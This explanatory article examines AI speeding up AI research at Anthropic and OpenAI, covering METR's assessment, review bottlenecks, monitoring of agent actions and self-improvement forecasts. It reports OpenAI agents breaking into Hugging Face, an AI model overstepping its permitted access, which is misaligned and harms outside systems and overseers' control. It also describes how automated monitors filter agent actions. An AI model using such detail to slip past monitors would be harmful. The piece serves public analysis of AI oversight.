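In 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that scores on the company's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. AI helped mostly by assisting researchers rather than through agents working entirely alone.

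Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it means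 the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

There is also a dispute about how much of the credit belongs to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

In this model, quadrupling labour increases progress only 2.1 times if computing power stays the same. If both quadruple, so does progress. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have bought more computing power for their experiments, and that counting this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but experiments use computing power too. Tadepalli's argument is based on the company's incentives, so figures for its actual research computing would be more convincing.

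Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities, and that computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These claims can both be true because researchers need computers to find out which algorithms are better.

Employees give much higher estimates of their own gains. In October, those using Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. An earlier poll had given a median of 4 times as much output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI was very unlikely to be as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything. People can write code much faster and still wait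 as long as before for meetings, experiments and decisions.

### Why review becomes the bottleneck

Computer scientists have a formula for this effect, called **Amdahl's law**. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of work that speeds up | Speed of that share | Speed of the whole |
|---|---|---|
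| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 80% | 100 times | 4.8 times |
| 80% | Instant | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 95% | 10 times | 6.9 times |

Once AI agents do 80 percent of the work ten times faster, giving them half of the remaining human work helps more than making them another ten times faster. The overall speedup can't exceed 5 times unless people hand over some of their remaining work or do it faster themselves.

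Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend ten choosing what to do and ten reviewing the results. If agents do the other 80 days of work in eight days, the project takes 28. Dropping the review would have shortened the original project by 10 percent, from 100 days to 90, but it would shorten the faster one by 36 percent, from 28 days to 18. The review takes as long as before, but it is now the most obvious place to save time.

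Running several projects at once doesn't remove the limit. If each needs 20 days of the same team's attention, the team can finish at most five in 100 days, however many agents it has. Hiring more reviewers would help if the company can find people able to judge the work.

The formula also assumes that the amount of work to review stays the same. If an engineer spends an hour a day reviewing code and the amount of code rises eightfold, reviewing it all carefully would take the whole working day. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

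The company now has Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. The company tested this on past work and found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Those bugs had got past the checks in use at the time, so a model can add something to human review. The test doesn't show what would get through if the model replaced people, because it left out the bugs that people had caught.

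A ten-day delay that prevents a serious fault in a model may still be worth far more than ten days of progress. But as with reviews of an agent's actions, the delay sets back the developer, while others bear much of the harm from a fault, so the pressure to drop the review grows as agents get faster.

### Which parts of the loop people still hold

Setting goals is the part of AI development that people control most firmly. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. People also chose the problems in Anthropic's experiments.

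Agents now do much of the generating and correcting in AI development, but they still need human help. KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé* reports that on OpenAI tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successful attempts required at least one human intervention. The agents can fix a program that crashes, but a researcher often has to redirect them when they lack context or start from a bad hypothesis.

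AI models are taking on the evaluator's role faster than the companies' accounts suggest at first. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent, but a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded. Another Claude model compared Claude's research suggestions with people's. A shared bias could inflate these results, as it could when one model both rewards and grades another's training.

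People can still pause or slow AI development projects, and OpenAI has done both. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company suspended reinforcement learning experiments on its latest models for two weeks. When GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities later raised new concerns, OpenAI cut the computing power for that family of models by 59 percent in a week. Much of that power went to other models, so the research as a whole did not slow as much as that project did.

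Somebody has to notice the problem before they can use this power. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time. Software checked all their actions before they took effect. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Reviewing a billion decisions by hand, at eight seconds each, would take about 14,000 people working full time for a month.

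A second system reads the agents' records afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automatic review and sends about 50 to people. Staff can judge only the records the software selects, though this may be a sensible use of their limited attention. The number of blocked actions, like users' acceptance rates, doesn't show how many harmful actions got through.

### Will the loop close?

Some well-informed people expect AI development to run without people within a few years. In May 2026, Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent, according to Futunn. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel,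 who had previously expected slower progress, wrote in November 2026 that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast that month, expects it to take longer. He gave about a 20 percent chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

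These forecasts don't all refer to the same event. A system could match the best researchers and still work under their direction. Extrapolations also depend heavily on the assumed curve. Claude's share of the work it "leads" rose from about 1 to 26 percent in six months. If that share keeps rising by 25 points every six months, it will reach 100 percent around February 2028. If it follows an S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of led to other work keeps multiplying by the same factor, it will reach 92 percent by February 2027. Neither curve shows when a person could stop supervising, because a person would still set the goals even if Claude "led" all the work.

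Much of the disagreement is about research judgement. Anthropic argues that great insights are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that models already do well. Even if models never learn to choose problems, each researcher can direct far more work than before. Sceptics can point to the 127 strong decisions, where the models usually suggested something worse. Judgement may improve like other abilities, but progress on tasks with clear scores isn't good evidence that it will.

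Computing power could also limit the pace. An agent can propose a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but it needs enough chips to run them. METR found no major obstacle likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the study.

The risks could also rise while people are still involved in the research. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking how far AI could speed up research without fully automating it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A safety rule that applies only once no people are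 involved would come too late if people had stopped being able to follow the work long before then.

If models begin to build their successors, small faults could become more serious. Suppose a fault affects one answer in 10,000 and becomes twice as common with each generation. After ten generations it would affect about one answer in ten. Nobody knows whether faults would grow like this, and more capable models might find and remove them instead. Anthropic admits that people may not be able to build the tools needed to tell which is happening.

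The company says it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development, and that it would expect to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers did the same in a way it could verify. Verification is hard because developers can hide a training run much more easily than a missile silo. A company that secretly continued could take the lead.

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants an international agreement that covers human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The agreement's effect on AI development would depend on what counts as control. If the rule were only that a person must approve every new model, a company could comply by having someone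 sign off after reading only a summary written by the previous model. A stronger rule would require people to have enough time, evidence and independent help to refuse a release. It would also bind competitors, so that a company wouldn't fall behind by taking that time.
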